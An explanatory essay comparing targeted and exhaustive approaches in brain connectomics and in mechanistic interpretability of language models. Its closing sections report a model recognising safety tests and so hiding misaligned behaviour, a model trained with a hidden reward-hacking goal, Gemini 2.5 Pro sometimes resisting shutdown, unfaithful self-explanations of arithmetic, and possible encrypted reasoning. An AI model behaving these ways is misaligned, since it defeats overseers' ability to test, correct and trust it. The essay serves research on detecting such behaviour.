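Targeted tracing may have succeeded in the retina and the compass as much because these circuits are well suited to experiments as because of the strategy itself. In the retina, experimenters can control the input by moving a light and record the output from ganglion cells. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* contrasts such sensory circuits with those deep in the brain, whose inputs and outputs are usually hard to identify. The fly's compass is a deep circuit, but anatomists can recognise the same neuron types from one fly to the next, and genetic tools let experimenters record from them or silence them.

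Both circuits are also made of repeated units. Similar starburst cells tile the retina, and the compass repeats in wedges around a ring, so Turner-Evans and colleagues could trace a few wedges and extend the result to the others. In a brain region without repeated structure, a small sample would reveal much less about the rest.

The hypotheses were also unusually mature. Barlow and Levick proposed their veto 46 years before anyone traced the starburst wiring, and the ring attractor preceded the tracing of the compass by more than two decades. In fly motion vision, according to *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, researchers searched for the neurons behind the standard model for over half a century, with little progress until genetic tools became available. Time spent tracing therefore greatly understates the work behind these answers.

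T4 had all of these advantages, and its first tracing still led to an incomplete explanation. Other targeted efforts failed because the method was too coarse, including most light-microscope studies of starburst wiring before 2011. Failures are hard to find, partly because a tracing project that ends without an answer is less likely to be published, so the published record probably makes targeted tracing look more reliable than it is.

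Complete maps are also not subject to this test, but for a different reason. A project without a fixed question cannot get the answer wrong, and its map is publishable whatever it contains. To compare the strategies fairly, researchers would have to write down their predictions before tracing a less familiar circuit, then report how many the results supported.

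## Targeted and exhaustive approaches to interpreting artificial neural networks

Researchers have to trace the connections in a brain, but the developers of an artificial neural network already have a file that lists every connection with its exact strength and sign. Even with that file, nobody can explain how a large language model does most of what it does. An exhaustive project in mechanistic interpretability therefore tries to explain every component of a network.

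The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on how neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed each other's methods, describes mechanistic interpretability as "a sort of connectomics in artificial systems". It quotes a 2020 article in which Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues imagined spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron in a network. In a 2012 debate described in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Sebastian Seung argued that a full connectome could reveal the brain's computations, and J. Anthony Movshon replied that the relation between structure and function was less straightforward. Artificial networks support Movshon's point, since researchers have their whole structure but still can't explain most of their function.

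### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A language model takes a text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, like the strength of a synapse. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. An activation is the value a unit takes for a particular text, like the activity of a neuron.

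Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). The MLPs contain the artificial neurons and process the information at each token separately. Each attention layer contains several heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. How much a head copies from each earlier token depends on the text, so the effective connections between tokens change with every input.

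Anatomists can identify an EPG neuron in any fly, but artificial neurons have no such fixed types, and most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a single concept, such as Texas. A circuit is a set of features, neurons or heads that together produce a particular behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare their map of connected features to a wiring diagram of the brain, but caution that biologists can define a cell clearly, while the concept of a feature "remains fuzzy".

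Experiments are much easier in artificial networks than in animals. Researchers can set any activation to any value, change nothing else, and rerun the network on the same text as often as they like. They can also knock out a component or replace its activation with the one it had on a different text. By comparison, the heat-sensitive block of the fly's PEN neurons was probably only partial.

Even so, nobody could explain a large network by trying every intervention. Some components matter only in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added component. A model with 144 attention heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads to switch off. The Transmitter also warns of "localization illusions", in which an intervention wrongly links part of a network to a function.

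### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known targeted study of a narrow behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

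A simple rule solves this task: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To find the heads responsible, the team worked backwards from the output, much as Briggman and colleagues had from ganglion cells. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution for a sentence containing three random names. A sharp drop in the model's preference for "Mary" meant that the head mattered. They then used the same method to find the heads that influenced those heads.

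The last heads in the circuit copy a name to the output. When the team applied the weights of one of these heads to a name, that name was among the model's top five predictions in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Other heads detect the repeated name, and another group steers the copying heads away from it. Four more groups bring the circuit to 26 heads. Each head matters only at certain words, so the circuit uses 1.1% of all combinations of head and word position.

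Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could do the task alone, whether it included everything the model used, and whether each head was necessary. The circuit did better than a simpler one but failed the hardest tests. When the team knocked out the copying heads, other heads that normally do not copy the name began to copy it. Physiologists ran into a similar problem when they removed one mechanism at a time from the starburst circuit.

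The study also left the MLP layers unexplained. Knocking out any one MLP layer after the first had little effect on the task, but knocking out all of these later layers left the model unable to do it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, criticised the circuit for being complex and for leaving out the MLP layers. The circuit has more than two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, so naming the heads leaves much of how they work undescribed.

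Labels for individual heads can also be less certain than they look. Researchers who later studied the same task in another model labelled one head as copying information from the previous token. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 150 ordinary texts, this head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### Addition on a circle

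Researchers have explained some much smaller networks in far more detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. The networks first memorised their training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking.

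The trained network represents each number as an angle, as the compass bump represents the fly's heading. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network combines the angles of the two inputs using standard identities, such as:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

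With a frequency of 14, the number 100 has an angle of about 140° and 50 has an angle of about 70°. They add up to 210°, the angle for 37. But 45 lies only 3° away, so a single frequency hardly separates it from the right answer. The network used five frequencies. If all five count equally, they give these scores:

| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
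| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

A sum of such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the network uses these frequencies, but a network could use them to add on a circle in more than one way.

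Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method that adds angles the Clock and proposed an alternative, the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network averages the two input points, and the direction of their midpoint indicates the answer. The two methods give different scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart the inputs lie on the circle. For inputs 90° apart it is 0.71, but for inputs 170° apart it is only 0.09, because their midpoint is almost at the centre, where its direction is hard to read.

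Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed at a constant value. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. When the team left only one circle in place, this network's accuracy fell to zero for inputs that differed by certain amounts, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. The team concluded that the difference in design had led the networks to learn different algorithms from the same data.

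Later researchers disputed this conclusion. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues analysed whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both designs use the same algorithm, with equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes a single algorithm for such networks. The disagreement is partly about how much two mechanisms can differ in detail and still count as the same, which even complete knowledge of the weights does not settle.

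### Tracing features in a commercial model

Lindsey and colleagues studied a much larger network, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They used a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first trained a 30-million-feature substitute for the model's MLP layers. For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. The result is an attribution graph, a wiring diagram for that one prompt.

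The method combines the two approaches. Researchers build the features without a particular question in mind, then use them to study a chosen behaviour. Fly researchers used the hemibrain in much the same way. The substitute model only approximates the original, and nobody can interpret the terms that correct its errors. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes.

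In one case, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. The direct path alone could have produced the answer, so they tested the intermediate step by replacing the Texas features with California features in the original model. The model then answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the answer, although the direct path may contribute too.

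### Planning or improvising a rhyme

The team's study of rhyme comes closest to the tracing of the starburst circuit, because two possible mechanisms would produce different activity. The first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The team expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. If it planned instead, features for possible final words should be active before the second line begins and should influence the words that lead up to the rhyme.

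Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". In a related experiment, they suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" at various points. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

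These results rule out pure improvisation for this couplet, because improvisation can't explain why a change made before the line begins alters both its wording and its ending. The team also added features for "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. Such tests were easy to repeat, and in some experiments the team generated 500 versions of a line.

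It is less clear how often the model plans without intervention. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the 30 million features may not have included one for the planned word. Adding a feature shows only that the model can use a plan, so the features already active in the original couplet are better evidence that it makes one.

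### Explaining every component

The most common exhaustive approach is to extract a large set of features from a model. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from many features, using only a few at a time. In principle, the features could cover everything the model represents, but the rebuilt activations always differ somewhat from the originals.

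Researchers at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then gave them lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and others from the team explain that they had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but were mostly wrong. The features were more useful for discovery, such as finding that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they want to study do better with a dataset made for that purpose.

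Another approach is to train a network that is easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers isolated the circuits for 20 simple tasks and found that they were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

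One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects an opening mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main parts have a total of only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the team thinks researchers might be able to find such a circuit without knowing the task first.

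Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. The sparse model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding this circuit therefore let the team find a weakness in models they had not traced.

The team explained only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a researcher-day. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team has begun to train sparse models that imitate ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

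Explaining weights one at a time is the nearest equivalent to tracing every synapse. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from the MLP layers and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 possible rules describing those places, and software selected the best. To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied also had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%.

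Suppose that removing a weight raises the prediction error from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.009, those places account for 10%, and the rule passes. The pass rates depended heavily on how strictly the team checked the rules:

| Network | Same text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
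|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are zero. Sparse training helps, but even in the best case about 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short explanation. A successful rule describes only when a weight matters, so researchers still have to work out what the weight contributes.

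Some components may be hard to explain because researchers are describing them in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a more obscure method than the one networks use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to an analysis suited to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. When the analysis was based on exponents, a few frequencies were enough to describe the network. Similarly, the ring in the fly's table of synapses appears only when the neurons are listed in the right order.

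### Using AI agents to label components

Labelling the 30 million features in the Claude study at one minute each would take a person about 250 years of full-time work, five times as much work as proofreading the hemibrain took. Researchers have therefore begun to give the labelling to AI agents.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits whose correct explanations were known from how they were built. The agent examined a component, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal with an intervention. With the best of four underlying models, the agent chose the correct role from five options for 79% of the 163 components. Always choosing the most common role would have been correct for 44%. Another model was best at describing what the whole circuit did, with 83% correct.

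Detailed descriptions of the components scored lower, at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis but planned an incomplete test, wrote code that failed, or never reached a clear result. The best agent correctly explained eight of ten components in an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model.

Haklay and colleagues compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human researchers. The agent used tools about 14 times per component, and its explanations appeared competitive with the human ones. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and ran no experiments itself did about as well. Evidence suggested that the underlying model had memorised the published answer for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human explanations were also incomplete,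 so disagreement with them did not always mean the agent was wrong.

Both teams gave their agents a circuit that researchers had already isolated, so the results provide little evidence of how well agents can find circuits. More capable models have appeared since these tests and would probably score higher, though they may also have memorised more of the published answers. Agents already greatly reduce the work of producing labels, so checking the labels makes up a larger share of the total work, as proofreading does in connectomics.

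### Complete understanding or practical problems

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a review by researchers from many companies and universities. Nanda, Lindsey and Heimersheim were among them, and their later work reflects quite different priorities.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the Google DeepMind team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed with progress and still faced several obstacles: features reconstructed activations imperfectly, backup mechanisms made knockouts hard to interpret, and many important behaviours now arose over long chains of reasoning and tool use. The team recommended starting from a "proxy task", a measurable problem in a current model that resembles one researchers expect to face in future systems.

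Their main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

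The example differs from targeted tracing in biology in its goal. The researchers who tested Claude needed to change its behaviour and could succeed while knowing little about the mechanism. Physiologists wanted to know how the retina computes direction, and changing a cell's responses would not have told them. A concrete question can also be about a mechanism, as in the study of rhyme, so choosing one does not require the pragmatic approach.

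Gao defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He adds that researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will work on a different kind of model. He argues that the field can measure progress by testing whether the circuits it identifies are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, but concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests.

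One commenter on Gao's essay replied that complete human understanding is unattainable because AI systems contain too much detail. Even a perfect answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, and backup mechanisms make this hard in practice. Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods are also limited, because training a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the signal without fixing the problem. The same commenter thought ambitious work might still succeed in time, partly because AI could do much of the labour.

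The disagreement has continued. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks whether pragmatic work can do more than strengthen existing safety methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging research by a chosen practical measure. On the other side, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) argues that interpretability should be judged by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that both positions are partly right but incomplete, and proposes training AI assistants that specialise in interpretability.

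*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. With so few people, a shift in priorities at one large laboratory can noticeably change what the field studies.

### Problems that nobody thought to look for

The main safety argument for exhaustive work is that a model might contain a dangerous mechanism that nobody suspects, which a targeted study can miss because it was designed to look for something else. Lindsey and colleagues want to examine models with as few assumptions as possible, because they expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it.

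One of their cases supports this view. They studied a model specially trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers. Unexpectedly, features related to these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. But the team already knew about the goal, so the case shows that open-ended methods can reveal unexpected details about a known problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes sparse autoencoders as useful in a harder test, in which researchers had to find a hidden goal without knowing what it was.

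Critics of exhaustive work can reply that current methods are far from exhaustive. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-related computations, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and a search finds such goals 25% of the time and never raises false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. If the search instead found 90% of such goals, the chance would fall to about 1.1%. Similarly, failing to find a connection in a poorly traced region of the hemibrain is only weak evidence that the connection is absent.

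Simpler methods can also reveal unexpected explanations. When Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown, they began by reading the reasoning it wrote before acting. The model seemed confused because it had been told both to finish a set of tasks and to allow the shutdown. After the team stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

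But written reasoning can be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the approximate total along one path and computing the last digit along another. When they asked how it had reached 95, its answer gave the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. A commenter on Gao's essay raises a more serious possibility, that a future system might encrypt its reasoning so that people couldn't learn it from the text.
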